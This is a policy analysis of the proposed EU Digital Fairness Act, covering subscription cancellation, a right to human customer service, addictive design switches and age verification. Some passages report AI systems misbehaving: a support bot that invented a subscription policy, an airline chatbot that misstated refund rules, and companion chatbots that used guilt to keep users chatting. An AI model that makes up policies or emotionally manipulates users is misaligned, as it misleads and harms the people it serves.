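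The Commission's guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) already says that unsubscribing should be as easy as subscribing, and that a trader who ignores this may be acting unfairly, according to Osborne Clarke. Authorities have applied the directive this way to Amazon Prime. Consumer groups complained in April 2021 about the many screens customers had to go through to cancel, and in July 2022 Amazon agreed to let Europeans cancel in two clicks. But that took more than a year and bound only Amazon. A general rule would spare authorities from repeating the process with every gym, dating app and newspaper.

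The argument fails for free trials. If a service told Inês clearly on 1 March that it would charge her €96 on the 31st, it broke no rule by charging her, so enforcement would not get her money back.

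## When could a consumer insist on dealing with a human?

Customers who can't get a refund or cancel a contract often end up dealing with a chatbot. The DFA would give consumers a "right to communicate with a human in customer service", according to the Commission's highlights, reproduced by EUbusiness. Consumer groups have wanted this for years. BEUC (2023) asked for "a right to a human interlocutor" alongside a right not to be tracked. The Commission's 2025 consultation listed customer-service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

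Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, said in a press release from her party, the SPÖ (2026), that passengers who claim compensation for a cancelled flight often get stuck in an endless chatbot loop and that many eventually give up.

Grossmann did not say how many passengers give up, but her example shows why competition may not solve the problem. A company loses sales if it answers questions badly before a purchase, but it may save money by handling claims badly afterwards. If an airline owes 1,000 passengers €400 each and 200 of them give up, it keeps €80,000.

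### How much has the Commission settled?

The Commission's highlights devote one sentence to the right, which leaves most of the practical questions open.

The DFA applies to traders, so an airline and an online shoe shop would presumably both have to let customers deal with a person. The highlights mention no exemption for small firms. Most small firms don't need one, because an employee usually answers the emails already. A two-person company whose app has 200,000 users would find it harder to comply.

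"Customer service" could cover only problems with an existing contract, or it could also include questions before a purchase. The Commission lists the right to deal with a human next to its rules on digital contracts and subscriptions, so the right may not help someone who bought a faulty washing machine in a showroom.

It is also unclear whether consumers could insist on speaking to a human. The right is to "communicate" with one, so a live chat or an exchange of emails might be enough. That would suit many people, but not someone who struggles to write or someone whose bank card a thief is using at that moment.

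The highlights also don't cover when in a conversation the customer could ask for a person, or how quickly that person would have to respond. Without a time limit, a company could offer a call nine days later. The right presumably belongs to Chapter III. If so, Article 29, which prohibits undermining the chapter, would help against the worst delays and against chatbots that answer every request for a person with another menu. But an authority would have to argue about what counts as too slow, which a fixed time limit in the text would avoid.

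### What EU law already requires

Online shops must already give customers a phone number and an email address, and let them reach the shop quickly and communicate with it efficiently. Inside Privacy concludes that a chatbot can't be the only way to contact a company. But the rule does not require a person to answer the phone, and software can now hold a phone conversation. The Fitness Check found that consumers have no right to demand a human that applies across all sectors.

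Consumers already have several narrower rights. EU law lets people buying financial services online insist on human intervention before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards, as Freshfields explains. In Ireland, these rules took effect on 3 July 2026, giving consumers the right to refuse a chatbot while buying a financial product (Hosford and Burne, 2026, *You now have a new legal right to speak to a human*). If the DFA's new right covers financial services, it would matter most to a bank's customers after the purchase, because they would no longer have to show that their case was "justified".

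If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to judge whether a loan applicant can repay, the applicant can ask for a human to review the result. The GDPR contains a similar safeguard for fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Because both rights concern decisions, they don't help a customer whose parcel never arrived.

The DSA requires online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces, to offer users a means of contact that isn't purely automated. Platforms also can't rely on software alone to handle complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts. Airlines and shops that sell only their own goods have no such duties, but the DFA would require them to offer customers human contact.

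The AI Act instead requires companies that build chatbots to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. This matters because chatbots can make things up, as customers of the programming tool Cursor found in April 2025. The software kept logging them out, and a support email signed "Sam" told them that a subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy. Some customers cancelled before the company corrected the mistake.

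If they had known Sam was software, they might have doubted the answer, but they would still have had nobody else to ask. The DFA would give them the right to ask for a person. The disclosure duty would make that right easier to enforce, because a customer who asks for a person may not be able to tell from the voice whether they have reached one.

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE considers the existing rules sufficient. Its consultation response stated that EU law already guarantees transparency and human oversight where automation is involved. In an earlier paper, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) pointed to the AI Act's rules for chatbots in high-risk areas and to the rights in financial services. Those examples are accurate, but neither guarantees that customers using an ordinary shop's chatbot can reach a human. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that customer-service assistants generally face minimal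 obligations under the AI Act.

### Stricter rules in Spain and California

Spain adopted a customer-service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity, telecoms and transport. They cannot rely on automated service alone, and customers can ask for a person. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and normally resolve complaints within 15 working days.

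From 1 January 2027, people in California will be able to demand a human agent. The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. The consumer advocate Christopher Elliott notes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) that other American states have also passed laws on reaching a real person.

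| Rule | Who has the duty | What the consumer gets | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFA, as the Commission summarises it | Traders | Communication with a human in customer service | None given |
| EU law on financial services sold at a distance | Sellers that use online tools | A human before the contract, and afterwards in justified cases | None |
| AI Act | Companies that build AI systems | Notice that they are dealing with AI | By the first interaction |
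| Spain's customer-service law | Large companies and basic services | A person on request | 95% of calls within three minutes |
| California's law | Companies serving Californians | A human agent | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |

The California rule is the better model for the DFA. A three-minute target suits an electricity company with a call centre, but a small online shop could not meet it without paying someone to wait by the phone. An appointment within a day costs much less and still stops a company from wearing its customers down.

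The DFA might add little for consumers in Spain, except against smaller companies, and it could even replace a precise national right with a vague European one. The UCPD bars stricter national rules within its field, and the DFA would presumably do the same. If the new right belongs to that field, companies could argue that Spain may no longer impose its three-minute target. Spain could reply that its law regulates service quality rather than unfair selling. Parliament and the Council could avoid the dispute by letting member states keep stricter rules on customer service.

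A New York City proposal would go further by requiring businesses' automated systems to give relevant and responsive help, as well as requiring businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026). The duty to give relevant help would benefit the many customers who don't care who answers as long as the answer is right. It would be harder to enforce, because an authority can much more easily check whether a person picked up than whether a chatbot's reply was relevant.

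### How well do chatbots serve customers?

AI models have become very good at the standard tests of customer service. One such test, τ²-bench, comes from Sierra, which sells customer-service AI. In its telecoms part, one AI model plays a customer whose phone isn't working, and the model under test has to find the fault, follow company policy and guide the customer through the repair. When Sierra published the test in June 2025, no model solved more than about half of these tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 96.7%.

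Customers' experience in 2025 was much worse than this suggests. Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries, and nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service said they got no benefit from it, almost four times the failure rate for AI use in general. Qualtrics sells tools for measuring customer satisfaction, so it has an interest in finding dissatisfaction, but that interest less easily explains why customer service did so much worse than AI use in general.

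One reason for the difference is that many companies still used older chatbots, which they can now replace with far better ones. Another is that the model in Sierra's test has the tools to fix the problem, whereas a company's chatbot may correctly identify that the company owes a customer €60 but have no way to pay it.

Companies' own figures are hard to interpret. Many track a "deflection rate", the share of enquiries that never reach an employee. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* by Unless, which sells such software, admits that this rate rises when customers give up as well as when the chatbot solves their problem. A better measure is how many customers come back with the same problem, although it still misses those who have given up for good.

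By that measure, Klarna's assistant did well. The Swedish payments company reported in 2024 that the assistant handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month, cut repeat enquiries by 25% and reduced the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two. Yet in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though the assistant still handled most chats.

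In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. But the bank employees' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged its needs.

Two companies don't establish a trend, and many others have presumably cut staff without regretting it. Klarna's case is still useful because the company decided that it needed people as well, even though its chatbot was excellent for its time and it had a strong incentive to save money.

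### Does a good chatbot still need a human behind it?

Companies can make a reasonable case against a right to human contact. A good AI system answers at any hour, in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and doesn't keep anyone on hold. Staff are expensive, and they make mistakes too. If software resolves nearly every problem, a law that requires a human fallback raises prices for all customers to fund a service that few of them need.

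The cost depends on how many people ask, though, and fewer will ask as chatbots improve. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 enquiries a month and each conversation with an employee costs €5. If a fifth of customers insist on a person, the shop pays €10,000 a month. If the chatbot is good enough that only one in fifty does, it pays €1,000. The right would therefore cost the most at companies with bad chatbots, whose customers need it most. A small firm would still have the fixed cost of keeping somebody available, but offering appointments would reduce it.

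The best argument for the right concerns authority. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, so it refused to pay. It later argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

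Moffatt had reached a human employee at Air Canada long before that. The employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline still didn't refund the difference. A right to communicate with a human would not have helped him, because he needed someone who could approve the payment.

The biggest weakness in the right as the Commission describes it is that a company could comply by hiring people who read out the chatbot's answers and have no power to change them. Customers would wait longer and get the same result. The EU's consumer credit rules avoid this by letting people ask for a review of the decision itself. The DFA could likewise require that the person who responds be able to correct an error, or pass the case within a fixed time to somebody who can.

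A company could also let its chatbot refund up to, say, €100, and many customers would then never ask for a person. Some problems would remain, such as when a fraudster has taken over a customer's account or a bereaved family's documents don't fit the form. In these cases the company's instructions to its software may be the problem, and somebody has to be able to depart from them.

Consumers who shop through AI agents may soon also use them to pursue refunds, and an agent can keep asking for a human indefinitely. If the right to deal with a human covers these requests, companies will have to pay employees to talk to software. Companies should be free to respond with AI agents of their own, provided that the consumer can still step in and ask for a human.

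## How would the act deal with addictive design?

Addictive design means features that encourage people to use a service compulsively or excessively. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their binding articles. Under Article 17 of the DFA, companies could keep addictive features but would have to let people turn them off.

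### How the features hold attention

Some addictive features remove the moments at which people would otherwise stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, and autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Feeds also mix dull posts with good ones unpredictably, and the chance that the next one will be good keeps people looking. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* lists such variable rewards, infinite scroll and streaks among the psychological triggers of addictive design.

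Other features bring people back to an app after they have left. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used the app and returns to zero after a missed day. Missing one Spanish lesson barely affects a learner's Spanish, but it can erase a 200-day streak, so the pressure to open the app grows with the streak. Unprompted notifications, such as "see what you missed today", also bring people back.

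Evidence on individual features is thin, though autoplay seems to increase viewing. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use* (2025), Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had some of 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off. They watched less per day and in shorter sessions than those who left it on. Notifications may matter less than people assume. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?* (2021), Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou had 37 people wear small cameras and found that 89% of their phone use began without a notification. Both results are suggestive at best because the studies had so few participants.

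### What Article 17 would require

The DFA's definition of addictive design covers features that can lead to excessive or compulsive use. Ströbele Romero lists infinite scroll, autoplay, streaks and misleading push notifications as examples, and Domínguez de Olazábal adds certain interactions with AI.

The AI category could cover a companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with guilt, teasing hints or similar tactics. In their experiments, such replies raised the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. An off switch is hard to imagine here because the tactic is part of the conversation. The company would probably have to retrain or instruct its model to stop using these tactics when users say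 goodbye.

The word "misleading" is puzzling for notifications, because the blacklist would already ban fake ones and nobody should need a switch for those. The switch would be far more useful for truthful notifications that arrive six times a day, and the final text should make clear that it covers them.

The duty would apply to traders in general, so social networks, language apps and subscription streaming services would all need switches. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that the option must be "very visible", according to Ströbele Romero. An authority would only have to prove that the switch was missing, not that anyone had used the app compulsively.

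A visible off switch is not much use if the app doesn't keep the user's setting. Facebook and Instagram let Europeans choose a feed not based on profiling, but the apps went back to the recommended feed when people reopened them. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The DFA's rule against circumvention should lead to the same result, but a sentence in Article 17 requiring apps to keep the user's choice would spare authorities from having to argue the point.

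The Commission could add features to Article 17 by delegated act, a power that raises the same constitutional doubt as its power over the blacklist. Recommender systems, the software that chooses what each person sees, are an obvious candidate. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) reports that they were among the addictive features behind the EU's demand for a "youth mode" in July 2026, but neither Ströbele Romero nor Domínguez de Olazábal mentions them in connection with Article 17. Removing TikTok's recommender system would make it a different product, which removing autoplay would not, so adding recommender systems to the article looks like a decision for Parliament and the Council.

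### Does time count as well as money?

The European Commission limits the rules on addictive design to business-to-consumer commercial practices. The rules would cover a free social network, because it supplies its service as a business and earns money from advertising, but a forum that volunteers run for fun could keep its infinite scroll without offering a switch.

The DFA would cover time as well as money because it treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. Agustín Reyna of BEUC welcomed the proposal as a tool to give people back control of "how much time and money they spend online" (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). But the act would protect the viewer's decision to keep watching, and their sleep only indirectly. If a well-informed adult wants to watch videos until three in the morning, consumer law gives little basis for intervening.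 That partly explains why the Commission chose a switch, which protects the user's ability to choose.

The American technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could make all engaging media addictive, including books and television. This is a fair criticism of the definition by itself, since thrillers also keep people up at night. However, the listed features are easier to separate from the works they deliver. Autoplay, unlike a cliffhanger, is part of the service rather than the story, so someone who turns it off can still watch the next episode.

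### How the KIDS Act differs

The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children, while the DFA would let adults keep or refuse them. If a company wrongly classed a harmless progress bar as addictive, it would add an unnecessary switch under the DFA, but under the KIDS Act it would have to remove the bar for every child. The KIDS Act therefore needs a more precise definition of addictive features, even if the DFA's can be broad.

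Companies with users of all ages would still have to apply both definitions to the same app. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, expected the DFA to address many of the designs that the KIDS Act targets. If the lists diverged, the same feature could count as addictive for a 15-year-old but not for a 25-year-old, who would then have no right to an off switch. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by using one core definition in both laws and adding to the KIDS Act's list any features that harm only children.

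Even with identical definitions, the transition at the age limit would be odd. A girl might use a video app for years without autoplay. Once she was too old for the KIDS Act's protection, the company could turn autoplay on, and she would have to find the setting to turn it off.

### Should the features be off from the start?

The Commission considered requiring companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Virkkunen conceded that addictive design can harm adults too, but argued that many of them like features such as streaks for exercise or language learning.

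Critics think this leaves too much to users. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of Parliament, wants the features off by default and told Ströbele Romero's outlet that shifting responsibility onto users is not enough. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for the same default, with features active only after an explicit choice and a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but says this is little evidence that they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended.

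She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the consultation was not representative and the percentage leaves out everyone who opposed action. Even among those supporters, a large minority did not pick the stricter rule.

TikTok wanted lighter rules than the Commission proposed. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, it favoured risk assessments and mitigation over universal bans on autoplay or infinite scroll, and asked that any new duty exempt the largest platforms, which the DSA already covers.

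#### The cookie-banner comparison

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens, predicted that the switch would become another "stupid cookie banner" that makes people accept or reject addictive features whenever they visit a site. She called the opt-out a historic mistake and pointed out that technology companies had asked for it.

The comparison works at least as well against her own side. Websites show cookie banners because EU law requires tracking to be off until the user agrees. An off switch can sit in a corner of the screen without interrupting anyone. If autoplay were off by default, the company would have a reason to ask every visitor to turn it on, and to keep asking. A protective default therefore needs a limit on how often companies can ask people to give it up. The DFA's ban on nagging could set that limit if it covers such requests.

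Van Sparrentak is right about the burden, though. Someone who uses 15 apps with three addictive features each would have 45 switches to find. A single phone setting that every app had to respect would reduce that number to one, whichever default the legislature chose.

### What research says about defaults and time limits

Defaults usually have a large effect on what people choose. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect big enough to turn an even split between two options into roughly 75 to 25 in favour of the default. But the effect varied widely, and in some studies there was none.

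Notifications offer a more direct comparison. For years, Android phones allowed them unless the user turned them off, while iPhones made each app ask first. In a 2018 benchmark, Accengage, a company that sold notification software, found that about 91% of Android users and 44% of iPhone users had notifications turned on. The two groups differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a 47-point gap. The iPhone figure also gives Virkkunen some support, because nearly half of the people who had to choose wanted the notifications.

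The best experiment on time limits is *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song. The economists gave some of about 2,000 American Android users a tool to set their own daily app limits. Those given the tool cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, so many evidently wanted to use their phones less. From the experiment as a whole, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the reduction the tool achieved.

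This is only partly good news for the Commission. The researchers offered the tool to people who had already agreed to take part in a study of phone use. A company would not want to promote such a switch, because it would lose advertising revenue each time someone used it.

TikTok's own tool did much worse. By default, it prompted teenagers after 60 minutes, but they could enter a passcode and continue. According to internal documents made public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. So a default doesn't achieve much if it interrupts a video and people can dismiss it in seconds. Turning off autoplay is different because it gives people a natural stopping point without telling them to stop.

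On this evidence, "off by default" would protect more people than a switch, and the Commission's reasons for rejecting it are much stronger for some features than for others. Virkkunen's example is her strongest because a person learning Spanish may well want a streak, and the app could offer one when they set a goal. Few people would probably miss infinite scroll if a "show more" button replaced it. The legislature could set different defaults for different features, requiring autoplay and infinite scroll to start switched off and having apps ask once about streaks.

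Such a rule would cost companies money. If people watch fewer videos, a service funded by advertising loses revenue roughly in proportion, while a subscription service may lose very little. But the lost revenue would come largely from viewing that people didn't actively choose, so it is a weak argument for keeping the features on.

### Is it really addiction?

ITIF also objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows that the listed features cause addiction. It is right about the diagnosis, as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder and gambling disorder but has no entry for social media. But games use streaks and notifications too, so ITIF's point doesn't hold for everything Article 17 would cover.

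The WHO's European office reported in *Teens, Screens and Mental Health* (2024) that 11% of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. The signs included being unable to control their use and neglecting other activities. The survey covered almost 280,000 people aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. However, a questionnaire can't diagnose anyone, and the pandemic may have contributed to the rise. The results also don't show which features, if any, were responsible.

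Other research suggests that people overestimate their own addiction. In *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Frequent use usually looked more like habit than addiction. In a second study, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it.

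The Commission's Joint Research Centre is also careful. Its *Addictive online design* (2026), published the same day as the proposal, describes problematic use as something that "might result" from such design and covers the gaps and disputes in the evidence.

The case for Article 17 doesn't require users to be clinically addicted. Most of Allcott and his colleagues' participants were not ill, but they spent more time on their phones than they wanted to, and consumer law can reasonably address that. The term "addictive design" is unfortunate because it invites ITIF's objection and, if Anderson and Wood are right, may discourage the people the rule is meant to help. "Attention-maximising design" would be more accurate.

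### The cases under the Digital Services Act

The Commission already uses the DSA against addictive design on the largest platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its first success involved TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain in April 2024 that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

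In preliminary findings on 6 February 2026, the Commission concluded that the main TikTok app's design breached the DSA and that features such as infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It also considered the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

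Preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram followed on 10 July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). The Commission wants their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine it up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026). The companies have a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

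These cases are hard to reconcile with Article 17. Under the DSA, the Commission criticised TikTok for relying on controls that users can ignore and told Meta to disable features that the DFA would let companies leave on. The Commission could answer that it has studied the risks of those apps, and that what suits Instagram may not suit a language course. That is a good reason not to impose identical rules on every trader, but a weaker reason for requiring only an off switch from a short-video app with 30 million users, which is too small for the DSA's strictest duties.

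## Would the act require people to prove their age?

The DFA would not require people to prove their age. Several of its bans protect only minors, but whether they apply depends on what the trader already knows about a customer or on whom the product is for. Articles 12 and 13, on personalised advertising and prices, state that traders need not process additional personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the DFA leaves age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) to the KIDS Act. If that proposal becomes law, many people, including adults, will have to prove their age.

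The Commission had considered using the DFA to regulate age limits for social media. In January 2026 Isabelle Pérignon, a senior official, told members of Parliament that the act might do this, according to *Age limits for social media may be regulated in DFA* (Brandstätter, 2026).

### What counts as knowing someone's age?

The bans on personalised advertising and prices apply when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a particular customer is a minor. Article 14, on virtual currencies, applies instead to products "directed at or known to be used by minors", and requires the trader to switch virtual currencies off for minors until a parent approves them. A colouring app with cartoon animals is directed at minors even if the company knows nothing about any individual user. A clothes shop may not be directed at minors, but it knows that a customer is a minor if she has entered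 a date of birth that makes her 16.

The phrase "reasonable certainty" comes from the DSA, which already bans online platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling and gives the same assurance about extra data. It means more than suspicion but less than proof. A date of birth, an account managed by a parent or a bank card issued to a child should normally be enough. Buying a school bag is weak evidence, because parents buy most of them. A company that has put a customer in a "13 to 17" audience for its own marketing will struggle to deny that it knew the customer was a minor.

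Marketing is often the best evidence of whom a product is for. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle US charges that YouTube had illegally collected children's data. YouTube presented itself as a general-audience site, but Google had told the toymaker Mattel that YouTube was ahead of television in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Age ratings are more ambiguous. A chess game can be suitable for three-year-olds without being aimed at them, so there is a dispute over how much the PEGI labels on video games should count.

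An "adults only" clause in the terms and conditions should not help a trader much. In its 2025 guidelines on the DSA, the Commission took the view that excluding minors in its terms does not by itself free a platform from its duties to them.

### A shopping app with no age data

A hypothetical app sells cheap clothes to a million people. It asks for an email address, a delivery address and a card number, but not a date of birth. A market survey suggests that 40% of its customers are between 13 and 17.

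The company behind the app could probably go on personalising its advertising. It knows that it has about 400,000 teenage customers, but the chance that any one customer is a teenager is only 40%, which is not reasonable certainty. The same applies to personalised prices, unless the company knows that the customer is vulnerable for some other reason. The answer changes if the app's software labels people who buy prom dresses and browse after school as "teen". The company might then rename the group "trend-led", and an authority would need the company's records to establish what the name meant.

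Suppose the app also sells coins that customers can spend on prize draws and discounts. The survey is good evidence that minors use the app, so the company would have to switch the coins off for them, but it doesn't know which customers are minors. It could switch the coins off for everybody and let adults turn them back on, though it would then have to decide how adults prove their age. It could also drop the coins and charge in euros.

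The cheapest check is to ask for a date of birth. But Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it. If the app's teenage customers lied as often, roughly 130,000 of them would pass as adults. The other 270,000 would tell the truth, and the company would lose money on each of them because the app could no longer show them personalised advertising.

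### Would traders check ages anyway?

Digital-rights campaigners expect age checks to spread even if the act doesn't require them. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi told Ströbele Romero that rules for minors alone create a need for age checks in more places. Fines can reach a percentage of turnover, and nobody yet knows exactly where reasonable certainty begins, so a cautious company might scan passports to avoid a dispute with an authority over what it knew.

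The opposite complaint is that companies benefit from not knowing a user's age under the threshold. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the bans on personalised advertising and prices are narrower than the headlines suggest, because of the threshold combined with the assurance about extra data.

The second complaint is more convincing for those two bans. They apply when a company knows that a user is a minor, which an age check would tell it. A company that wants to personalise therefore has a good reason not to check, and a sentence in the law supports that choice. For virtual currencies, the campaigners have the better argument. A trader that knows its audience includes minors has to treat them differently, so it must either find out which users are minors or restrict everyone.

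California's privacy law treats a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age as knowing it. A similar provision in the DFA would cover a company that deletes its date-of-birth field or renames its teenage audience, without requiring anyone to prove their age. The DFA's rule against circumvention might also cover such companies, but that is less certain when a company has never collected users' ages.

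Domínguez de Olazábal would prohibit practices that harm everyone, whatever the user's age, and add protections for children only where they need them. Her approach needs the fewest age checks. It makes most sense for practices that have little value for adults, and is less suitable for those that adults may want.

### What the KIDS Act would require

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Press coverage concentrated on a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account alone, but the draft has more than 40 articles, as the media-law scholar Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, points out. On social networks and video-sharing platforms, it would work as follows:

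| Age | Access |
| --- | --- |
| Under 13 | No account of their own. Parents could give children from the age of 3 restricted access to video services designed for them, for up to an hour a day |
| 13 and 14 | An account that a parent sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with protective design rules |
| 18 and over | Their own account, without the protective rules once the provider has established their age |

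The age limit would apply only to services with certain risky features, such as livestreaming to the public, contact with strangers or recommendations based on profiling. According to Dreyer, every large platform currently has at least one of them, and small providers get no exemption. The limit would apply to accounts, so a 12-year-old could still watch videos on a site that doesn't require an account.

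The design rules would extend to online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. Non-profit encyclopedias and educational services are exempt. The draft also excludes messaging services, which Dreyer finds remarkable because much of the risk from unwanted contact arises there. Providers that break the rules could face fines of up to 6% (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

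#### Why adults would have to show their age

Providers would have six months to establish whether existing account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check where they are already highly certain that the holder is at least 15, for example because the person opened the account in 2009 or has registered a credit card.

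Adults would face a second check if they wanted the full service. Galissaire explains that the protective design rules apply to everybody by default, until the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18. The Commission rejected turning addictive features "off by default" for adults in the DFA, but the KIDS Act seems to have the same result on social media and video platforms for any adult who doesn't prove their age. Adults who value their privacy would get a less addictive version of the app, and the platform would have a strong commercial reason to persuade them to verify.

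Chapter V of the draft determines when a provider must verify age and when an estimate is enough. Verification relies on a document or an official credential, while estimation uses a person's face or online behaviour and is less exact. In 2024 the American standards institute NIST found that the best software it tested was wrong by about three years on average on a large set of visa photographs. That error is too large for telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so services often accept only faces that look well over the limit and ask everyone else for a document. According to *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026), regulators tolerate false-positive rates of 3% to 10%. If a false positive is a minor who passes as an adult, a service with 400,000 teenage users would let through between 12,000 and 40,000 of them.

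#### How the DFA depends on it

Leaving age assurance to the KIDS Act works for a video game, which that act would cover, but not for the clothes app, because shopping apps are not on the act's list of services. Neither proposal would clearly oblige that app to learn its customers' ages.

App stores could fill the gap, since the KIDS Act does cover them. Apple already offers a tool that lets an app request a user's age range without seeing a document or an exact date of birth. If stores established ages reliably and passed on the result, the clothes app's developer could comply cheaply. But the developer would have to choose to request the information, and the DFA as drafted gives them little reason to.

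The KIDS Act is also only a proposal. The Commission took public feedback until 26 November 2026 and will pass a summary to Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. If they reject the age-assurance rules, the DFA's protections for minors will depend on what traders already know about their customers' ages.

### How the EU's age verification app works

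Von der Leyen presented a free EU app for proving one's age on 15 April 2026, and told platforms that there were "no more excuses", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *EU Unveils Age Verification App as Social Media Bans Gain Steam* (2026). The app works in four steps:

1. The user proves their age once, for example with a passport or an identity card.
2. An approved issuer sends a batch of digitally signed tokens to the phone. Each token states only that the holder is above a certain age.
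3. When a website asks for proof, the app hands over one token, and the website checks the signature.
4. The app doesn't use that token again, so two websites can't recognise the same person by comparing tokens.

The website receives confirmation that the visitor is over 18, for instance, but not their name or exact age. The issuer knows the person's name but not which websites they visit. This is much safer than sending a photograph of a passport to every site. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed about 70,000 users' identity photographs through a contractor. Users had submitted many of these photographs to appeal a decision about their age.

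The issuer and the website could still identify the visitor by matching their records, because both have seen the same signature. In 2024 a group of cryptographers raised this problem about the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which use similar technology. The solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that lets a phone show it holds a valid token without revealing the token. If every issuer and website had to support such proofs, users would no longer have to trust them not to match records.

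The app has also had security problems. Shortly after the launch, the security consultant Paul Moore reported that someone with access to a phone's files could reset the app's PIN and keep using the owner's proof of age. A teenager could use this flaw to pass as a parent, but it would not reveal the parent's identity to a website. A patch can fix the flaw, but it would not stop an 18-year-old from lending an unlocked phone to a younger brother. Every system that checks a device instead of a face has this limitation.

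The Commission wants member states to make such tools available by 31 December 2026, but it set that date in a recommendation, which governments are not legally obliged to follow (PPC Land, 2026, *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use*). The Commission has also promised a list of approved providers and called for independent security checks (European Commission, 2026, *Commission urges fast rollout age verification app*). In the longer term, it wants people to use their EU identity wallets instead (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

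### The dispute over age checks

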